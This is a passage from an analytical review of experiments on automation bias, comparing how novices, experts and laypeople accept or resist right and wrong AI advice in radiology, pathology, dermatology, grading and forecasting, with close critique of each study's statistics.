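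The gap between beginners and experts is large relative to the variation within each group, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But there were only five experts, and the experimenters chose the errors. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large the harm is.

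The experiment's format may also have encouraged deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging read mammograms unaided, then read them again four weeks later with an AI system's output and their own earlier answers in front of them. They changed only 9.7 percent of their BI-RADS categories. The format was not the only difference between the studies, though, because these residents used a real product, while the experiment's suggestions were designed to be wrong 30 percent of the time.

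### False alarms about aneurysms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided readings that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three board-certified neuroradiologists. On ten of the scans, the program had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

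Without the program, the three groups did about equally well on the places it would wrongly flag. The residents were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings, the radiologists in 18 and the neuroradiologists in 19. When they saw the false alarms, the number fell to 7 for the residents and 14 for the radiologists but stayed at 19 for the neuroradiologists. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false findings, compared with 9 without the program.

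This is better evidence than the mammography experiment that experience improves resistance itself, because the groups started at the same level. However, each set of 30 ratings came from only three people, so one unusually stubborn or compliant reader could have changed a group's result considerably. The neuroradiologists' total could also have stayed the same because changes of mind in opposite directions cancelled out.

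The residents also gained the most from the program. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program. Together, the three residents found about 11 more aneurysms with it, but they also recommended 12 more MRIs for false findings. A person who believed whatever the program flagged would show the same pattern. The neuroradiologists had little to gain because they already found 94 percent alone.

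Doctors may sometimes follow a system's advice without believing it. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

Kim and colleagues measured resistance only to false alarms, where the program points to a place that an expert can inspect and dismiss. When an AI system misses a cancer, it marks nothing for the reader to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these cases, so their expertise may have less chance to help.

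The mammography results fit this explanation. Beginners were more likely than their seniors to follow a suggestion that rated a breast as more suspicious than it was. In Romeo and Conti's account of the same experiment, seniority affected commission errors but had little effect on omission errors.

### Student and qualified radiographers

Radiographers take X-ray images and, in some countries, also interpret them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of arms or hands from a pool of 21 and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI model, followed by the model's diagnosis, and could change their answer after each. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

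On the examinations where the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0 percent alone to 49.4 percent with the model. The qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. These are relative losses of about 16 percent for the students and 6 percent for the radiographers. When the model was right, the two groups gained about equally, 13.0 points for the students and 14.7 for the radiographers. The radiographers therefore seem to have been more selective, not just more reluctant to change their minds.

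The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The comparison under wrong advice rests on 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, spread over nine examinations. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant under any condition, and Rainey and colleagues did not test whether accuracy fell more in one group than in the other. The groups did differ significantly in how often they reported changing their decision after seeing the model's diagnosis, at 32.7 percent of the time for students and 19.3 percent for radiographers.

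The model's errors may also have been unusually easy to catch. Before receiving any advice, participants were right on 62.3 percent of the examinations that the model got wrong, but on only 49.2 percent of those it got right. Advice is more dangerous when the system fails on the same cases that people find hard.

### Experience and anchoring in pathology

In the pathology experiment described in the first section, experts estimated tumour cells alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's help. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also used the experiment to look for anchoring, the tendency for a piece of information to pull later judgements toward it. In their statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. Part of the AI's weight may not reflect anchoring,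 because the experts and the AI judged the same images, and a fresh estimate made without the AI would also tend to resemble the AI's whenever both were roughly right. No group made a second estimate without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the shift the AI caused.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it fully, and sorted participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, or 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. Only two of the 28 participants had less than 5 years' experience, while 15 had more than 15 years', so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

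The reliance measure also counts any change between the two estimates, whatever caused it. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30 percent and the AI estimates 50 percent. If the pathologist's second estimate is 40, reliance is 0.5, even if the pathologist ignored the AI and judged the image differently two weeks later. A second estimate of 20, which moves away from the AI, still gives a score of 0.25. If experienced pathologists are more consistent from one day to the next, they will seem to rely less on the AI.

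Even if the experts did rely less on the AI, this was not necessarily an advantage. The measure of reliance does not distinguish right advice from wrong, and the AI improved the experts' estimates on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. An expert who ignored the AI more often may have avoided some errors but missed some corrections.

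### Which radiologists does AI help?

The largest study of differences between radiologists found no advantage for seniority. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, with and without AI. The radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that a patient had each of 15 conditions. Their error was the distance between that number and a reference probability, and the benefit of AI was the reduction in error.

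AI helped some radiologists and hindered others, with effects ranging from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase. Without AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools did not explain the variation. When Yu and colleagues combined all three to predict who would benefit more, average error fell by 0.07 points in the group expected to benefit more and by 0.09 in the other group. The margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, though not a very large one.

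This result need not conflict with the mammography and aneurysm experiments. They measured what happens when advice is wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of advice that was usually close to right. The AI was wrong by more than 80 points in only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in which it was within 20 points. Those gross errors raised the radiologists' own error by an average of 16.8 points. But they were so rare that even if senior radiologists had lost ten points less than junior ones on each, the average benefit of AI would have differed between the groups by only about 0.02 points.

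The studies also compared different levels of experience. Dratsch's beginners had read mammograms for an average of five months, and the residents in the aneurysm study had at most a year of neuroradiology. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at the median of six years' experience. Both findings could be true if experience protects people a great deal in the first few years and very little after that. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on detecting lung nodules, warns that researchers define "junior" so inconsistently that comparisons with senior readers are unreliable.

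Yu and colleagues also tested skill directly, by asking whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI benefited more from it. They found no significant link overall. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

To get this result, Yu and colleagues had to remove a statistical illusion called regression to the mean. Two equally good radiologists might each get 80 of 100 cases right on average, but on one set of cases, by luck, one gets 85 and the other 75. If they then read the cases again with a useless aid, we would expect both to score about 80, and the aid would seem to have helped the lower scorer and hindered the higher scorer. The researchers avoided this by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but spurious link appeared between skill and benefit.

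### Do computer prompts hinder the best readers?

An older finding may suffer from this problem. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial of computer-aided detection, an earlier technology that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Fifty professionals, 30 of them radiologists, had each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, both with and without the marks. The original researchers had found no significant effect on accuracy, and no evidence that the marks affected able and less able readers differently.

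Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses were cancelling out. They measured each reader's skill without the marks, as the share of cancers the reader sent for further tests minus the share of healthy cases sent. They measured each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it unaided. The marks raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the six most skilled readers' rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points. In total, that is about 32 more detections by the less skilled readers and 13 fewer by the most skilled.

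The software's misses could explain the loss. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. A good reader who took an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there would miss cancers they could have found alone. In two earlier studies by the same group, which deliberately included many cancers the software had failed to mark correctly, radiologists detected fewer cancers with the software than without it.

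But the six readers were classed as the most skilled partly because they did well in the unaided session, which the researchers then used as the baseline for measuring the harm. In that session, they detected 40.4 percent of the difficult cancers, compared with 29.3 percent for the other readers. If their whole advantage had been luck, we would expect them to fall by about 11 points on a second reading, even if the marks had no effect. They fell by 14.5 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Some of their advantage was surely real, so luck probably explains only part of the fall, but it could be a large part.

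Povyakalo and colleagues considered this objection and thought it unlikely to matter, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they detected unaided. The p-value was 0.08, which is weak grounds for assuming there was no link. They also called their analysis exploratory, and chose the cutoffs between stronger and weaker readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where the effects appeared. Their result is a good reason to check whether computer aids harm strong readers, but it does not establish that they do.

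### Years in practice and measured skill

Years in practice are sometimes a poor guide to skill. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* describes two radiologists who assessed lung tumours with and without a computer model. The one with 26 years of experience improved significantly with the model, while the one with 15 years, who was more accurate without it, did not. Two people are too few to generalise from, but ranking them by years of experience would have placed the radiologist who was less accurate without the model higher.

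Skill and seniority should also affect reliance differently. Skilled readers get more cases right on their own, especially difficult ones, so wrong advice can change more of their answers from right to wrong. The best readers could therefore lose the most accuracy, as Povyakalo and colleagues reported, even if they resisted wrong advice as well as anyone else.

Senior doctors may resist wrong advice better partly because they are more confident. In the pathology study, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied somewhat less on the AI, and Dratsch's beginners had very little confidence in their own readings. But confidence makes people keep wrong answers as well as right ones, so it improves their decisions only if they can tell the two apart. Long practice can help with that too, for example by teaching neuroradiologists what a harmless loop in a blood vessel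 looks like. This knowledge is specific to the task, and a senior doctor may not have it for every kind of image.

The findings are therefore mostly compatible. Specialists probably do resist false alarms in their own field better than beginners, but years in practice are a poor predictor of who gains from AI overall. The strongest readers may still abandon correct answers when the system fails on difficult cases.

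Neither experience nor unaided skill predicted how much AI helped a radiologist, so Yu and colleagues suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to a particular system, on cases like those they will see in practice. A test of resistance to wrong advice would need far more AI errors than doctors normally encounter, because a representative sample would contain too few to assess individual doctors.

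## Are professionals better than laypeople at noticing that a system is wrong?

Professionals seem to notice a system's errors better than laypeople when they know something about the case that they did not learn from the system. Physicians treating an invented disease they could know nothing about made much the same mistakes as laypeople. But in another experiment, teachers left part of a wrong answer uncorrected even though they could see the right one.

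Comparisons between junior and senior doctors do not show how much professional training as a whole contributes, because even a junior doctor knows far more medicine than most patients. Comparisons between professionals and laypeople could show this, but few experiments give both groups the same task.

### Laypeople and physicians judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested how people respond to an AI system's diagnoses of skin conditions. In one experiment, 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. They first read a tutorial on the signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each then judged 12 images, both with and without the AI's diagnosis, which was right for ten and wrong for two.

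Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by a large language model. The researchers gave the language model the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reasons to a layperson.

| What laypeople saw with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
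|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model explained the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. The tutorial had just taught participants to look for asymmetry, so the explanation matched almost the only thing they knew about identifying melanoma.

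Laypeople who read the explanations still became 7.7 points more accurate overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If they had just as readily followed an AI that was right on only about 61 percent of images, their accuracy would not have improved.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation came with the diagnosis. But this can't be compared with the laypeople's loss of 21.1 points, because the physicians had a much harder task. They had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for images that could show any of 34 conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time.

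Accuracy that starts at 11.5 percent cannot fall by 21 percentage points. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 images. If the physicians were as accurate on those images as on the rest, every ten physicians together had only about three correct answers that could have become wrong.

It is also possible that the physicians followed the AI's errors fairly often even though their accuracy held steady, because switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have changed their accuracy. The laypeople had only two options, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have been right before.

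Zewe reports in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. Their accuracy rose about 8 points less with written explanations than with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Medical students and physicians on the same task

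A fairer comparison is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 13 points. Participants with more expertise in skin conditions were also less likely to be deferential.

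However, physicians can count as deferential on this measure just because they don't know the answers. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right on 11.5 percent of images would get two difficult images both wrong 78 percent of the time, and three all wrong 69 percent of the time, and would then be labeled deferential. Students may have been labeled deferential more often simply because they knew less dermatology.

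The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants were worse at the task without AI. Among laypeople, for instance, they were 65.8 percent accurate, compared with 72.5 percent for the others. Weaker participants may well defer more, but they would also have met the definition of deferential more often even if they never deferred.

Half of the participants saw the AI's diagnosis before giving any answer. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions of only about 19 people each, so this difference amounts to roughly four physicians. Laypeople's deference was an average of 8.4 points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, which was not statistically significant. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy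 in either group.

Still, the direction matches what Agudo and colleagues found. Physicians may be resistant partly because they had settled on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### Physicians and an invented disease

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts check an AI's explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience can treat the explanation as part of the evidence. If Xu is right, physicians should lose their advantage when they have no relevant knowledge.

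Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, created such a situation in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. The physicians, who averaged more than ten years' experience, imagined treating an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

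The classification was false because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

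| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated with the working drug | 89% | 56% |
| Share treated with the useless drug | 78% | 37% |
| Rating of the working drug (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Rating of the useless drug (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians rated the useless drug almost as highly as the working one. Their ratings depended on the AI's label but hardly at all on how many patients recovered without treatment. Some may have thought the question asked how often treated patients recovered, which was 70 percent in both experiments and close to their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. But then they should have rated the drug at about 70 for the other patients too, and those ratings were about 20 points lower.

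Trusting the label also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left an average of only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. But missing data cannot fully explain their ratings. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway, yet they still rated the drug at 47 for this group.

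In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 "lowly sensitive" patients. With real patients, these errors would have done harm, because about seven more of them would have recovered with the drug.

Laypeople had made similar errors in earlier experiments. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), 99 internet users and 170 psychology students also rated the drug as more effective for patients with the "sensitive" label. Internet users with an ample budget for the working drug gave it to both groups of patients about equally often, but the physicians did not, so in this respect they did worse. The comparison is loose, though, because the earlier instructions stressed the budget and did not attribute the classification to an AI.

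The physicians' trust in the label was partly justified. Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, and most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A physician who assumed that the classification was based on data from thousands of patients could reasonably keep believing it after seeing 60 more. But this reasoning does not justify the ratings of the useless drug, because the instructions warned that the drug was not yet proven effective.

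The physicians had to compare recoveries with and without the drug to discover that it was useless. This skill belongs more to experimental science than to medical practice. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* suggests that people can partly learn this skill. Vinas and colleagues likewise think physicians trained in clinical research might do better, but they did not test this.

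### Does expertise help only by supplying independent evidence?

Expertise may help people notice a system's errors only when it gives them evidence about the case that is independent of the system, which would explain both sets of results. A primary care physician, for example, can compare a rash with others they have treated. No physician had seen a case of Lyndsay syndrome, so medical training gave them no reason to doubt the AI's label.

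The explanation also suggests that some expert opinions are a better check on a system than others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but that giving them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent, which Agarwal and colleagues identify as an error. If an X-ray has a shadow that happens to resemble pneumonia, a radiologist and the AI may both diagnose pneumonia because of it, so their agreement should count for less than two separate findings. A doctor who also knows that the patient has no cough or fever has better grounds for questioning the AI.

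But independent evidence does not help people who fail to use it. The physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome saw 60 outcomes that did not depend on the AI, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had other instruments to check. Expertise can therefore fail because it supplies no evidence about the case or because people give the evidence too little weight.

### Teachers who could see the right grade

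Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested professionals who had all the evidence they needed to check a grade. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, with a checklist that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect. The work had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system.

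The grade was always a 5, which was either too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

When the original grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if the label named a colleague and 1.58 points if it named an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. After adjustment for differences between teachers and regions, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent.

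The wrong grade influenced the teachers more than the label did. The original grade was off by three points, and on average the teachers removed only about half of that error, even when they thought a colleague had made it. They corrected lenient grades even less, perhaps because they were reluctant to take marks away from a student. In those cases they ended up 1.93 points from the right grade with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

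The teachers only had to count to five to work out the right grade from the checklist, so their errors did not come from a lack of knowledge or evidence. But no laypeople took part, so the experiment cannot show whether being a teacher helped.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73 percent of the AI label's effect on harsh grades. This evidence is weak because the teachers gave their views only after choosing a grade. They also rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, even when the grade was harsh. Megalokonomou says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust "didn't make them more vigilant."

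With harsh grades, the AI label had its largest effects on these groups:

| Teachers | Extra error with the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 points |
| Teachers confident with technology | 0.49 points |
| Teachers under 51 | 0.46 points |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 points |

The effect was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree and those less confident with technology. It did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Goulas and colleagues warn that the margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, so the groups may differ less than the estimates suggest. The effect measures only how much worse teachers did with an AI label than with a colleague label, so a group that followed both equally would show no effect even if it graded badly.

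### Strong and weak quiz players

Quiz players often resisted wrong advice. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI systems as teammates. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. The questions were deliberately hard for both people and AI.

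The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for an AI teammate picked at random. The final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, so the players must have been fairly good at choosing among the available answers.

Teams that started with a right answer kept it 98 percent of the time. That figure overstates their resistance to wrong advice, because it includes questions on which one or both AI systems agreed with them. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10 percent of the time. That rate is still low, which fits the idea that independent evidence helps people resist wrong advice, since the players had already recalled an answer. But answering first probably helped too, and they could discuss the advice with human teammates.

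Teams that knew more answers were not better at using AI. They tended to reject right suggestions, while teams that knew fewer answers tended to accept wrong ones, and teams in the middle had the best balance. Knowledge may have affected how readily teams accepted advice more than how well they could tell right advice from wrong. But with only nine teams, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

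### What participants have at stake

Laypeople may also follow wrong advice in experiments because they have little reason to check it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and asked them about things they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowdworkers often try to finish quickly so they can move on to the next paid task.

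All four studies that found no automation bias tested professionals on tasks like those in their own work. Three other studies that tested professionals this way found some automation bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. These counts are approximate because the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that a lack of incentive could be a major cause of the automation bias in earlier research.

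This could explain several of the results on professionals and laypeople about as well as independent evidence does. Xu and colleagues recruited laypeople through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, but recruited physicians through clinical networks and medical platforms. The physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome also came from Prolific and knew that their patients did not exist. The Greek teachers' only reward was a half-euro donation to charity. The quiz players, by contrast, were competing at something they enjoyed.

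Neuroradiologists resisted false alarms about aneurysms better than residents did. Incentives are a weaker explanation for this difference, since both groups read the same scans under the same conditions. Neuroradiologists probably did better because of what they knew, unless the residents cared less about getting the scans right.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by recruiting physicians and laypeople in the same way and randomly offering participants either a large or a small reward for accuracy. Everyone would do two tasks. One would be telling melanomas from moles, which both groups can attempt, and the other would be treating an invented disease. If expertise helps by providing independent evidence, physicians should resist wrong advice better than laypeople on the skin images but not on the invented disease, whatever the reward. If incentives matter more, the larger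 reward should make both groups better at resisting wrong advice on both tasks.

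## Do experts reject advice that is right?

Experts often give correct advice less weight than it deserves, but it is less clear that they do this more than other people. National security professionals discounted algorithmic forecasts more than laypeople did. Differences between specialist and non-specialist doctors were small or uncertain. Laypeople also undervalued AI predictions.

Calibrated trust requires accepting correct advice as well as resisting wrong advice, and a person who ignores every recommendation does only the second. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an AI system gets 90 right, including 15 of the 20 that the doctor gets wrong. A doctor who ignores the system avoids five errors that it would have introduced but makes 15 others that it would have corrected. Schemmer and colleagues therefore score accepted corrections separately from resisted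 errors.

### National security professionals and algorithmic forecasts

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 laypeople recruited online. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a cyber attack would lead to Western sanctions before the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and could revise their answers.

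Laypeople gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, so they were not especially averse to algorithms. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labeled as human, but the laypeople were more accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic. Logg et al. conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the advice.

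The professionals clearly discounted the advice, but the evidence that this was a mistake is weak because it rests on only three events. The researchers used the Brier score, which adds the squared error in the probability that an event happens to the squared error in the probability that it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and answering 50 percent always scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on the United Kingdom and 1.55 on the sanctions. It put the chance of sanctions at 12 percent, and they came two days before the deadline. Its average score was 0.68, so someone who adopted all three forecasts would have done worse than someone who answered 50 percent each time. If the sanctions had come a week later, the same forecast would have scored 0.03.

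### What doctors think of advice and what they do with it

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. The internal and emergency physicians also read chest X-rays in their work but have less training in doing so. Each X-ray came with advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

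The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The label did not significantly affect the other physicians' ratings or how accurately either group diagnosed the X-rays.

The radiologists were somewhat better at recognising bad advice. About 28 percent of radiologists gave the right diagnosis on both X-rays with wrong advice, compared with 17 percent of the other physicians. Another 28 percent of radiologists got both wrong, compared with 42 percent of the others. Because everyone received advice on every X-ray, the experiment cannot show whether either group undervalued advice in general, as Logg's professionals did.

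The radiologists' low opinion of AI advice may not be stable. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment in which all the advice was correct. Radiologists rated the advice about equally whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they were more confident in their diagnoses when it was.

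### How much weight does an AI prediction deserve?

Bayes' rule provides a standard for judging whether a person gives advice too little weight. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after seeing the prediction = own odds × strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not, given everything the doctor already knows. If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 percent, the odds are 1:4. A prediction that is six times more likely in patients with pneumonia than in those without it raises the odds to 6:4, a 60 percent chance.

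Agarwal and colleagues used this benchmark to find out why the radiologists in their experiment gained nothing on average from AI predictions. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without seeing the AI's probabilities. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants.

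To describe how radiologists departed from Bayes' rule, the researchers took logarithms and added two weights:

log(odds after) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

A person who follows Bayes' rule gives the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, so the AI's evidence counted less than a third as much.

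The radiologists' second error, described in the previous section, was treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. In the model that best fitted their answers, they ignored the condition "given everything the doctor already knows".

Radiologists who only underweighted the AI's prediction would not make worse decisions because of it. The prediction would move their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision it changed would improve. But treating the prediction as independent of their own assessment can move the estimate in the wrong direction.

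Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. Taken alone, the AI's figure is a warning, because it is three times the overall rate. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so 30 percent is reassuring if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is a real sign of disease. If, among patients with a shadow like this, a figure of 30 percent is only 0.6 times as likely in those with the condition as in those without it, Bayes' rule lowers the radiologist's estimate from 40 to 29 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as a separate warning, and uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, raises the estimate to 50 percent.

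When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates after seeing it, although under Bayes' rule they should have lowered them. Their accuracy fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain and improved when it was confident that a condition was absent, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The weight of 0.26 probably overstates how dismissive the radiologists were. It is their response relative to the strength the AI's evidence would have if none of it overlapped with their own, and overlapping evidence should count for less. In an alternative model that fully allowed for the overlap, the weight was 0.53. That model fitted the data less well, but under it, too, radiologists made too little use of the AI.

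### Why radiologists and AI might work better apart

Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues asked who should read each X-ray: a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They weighed the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient.

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists were with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate without its prediction. Readings also took about 4 percent longer when radiologists saw the prediction. A radiologist with AI was therefore the best choice in few cases. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the best policy sent about half of the cases to radiologists, mostly without the AI's prediction, when a missed diagnosis was very harmful.

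This conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors. If they had followed Bayes' rule, seeing the AI's prediction would have helped them in many more cases. The researchers also considered one condition at a time. A hospital that let the AI rule out one condition might still need a radiologist to check the same X-ray for others, which would reduce the savings.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people who were not professionals also underused good advice. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's assessment. They relied too little on the AI's confident assessments and would have been more accurate if they had followed them. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's assessment in those cases added almost nothing.

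### An AI prediction and a dipstick test with the same accuracy

The radiologists saw predictions from only one source, so their experiment does not show whether they would also have underweighted a familiar test. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested this with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each physician read descriptions of six patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the chance again.

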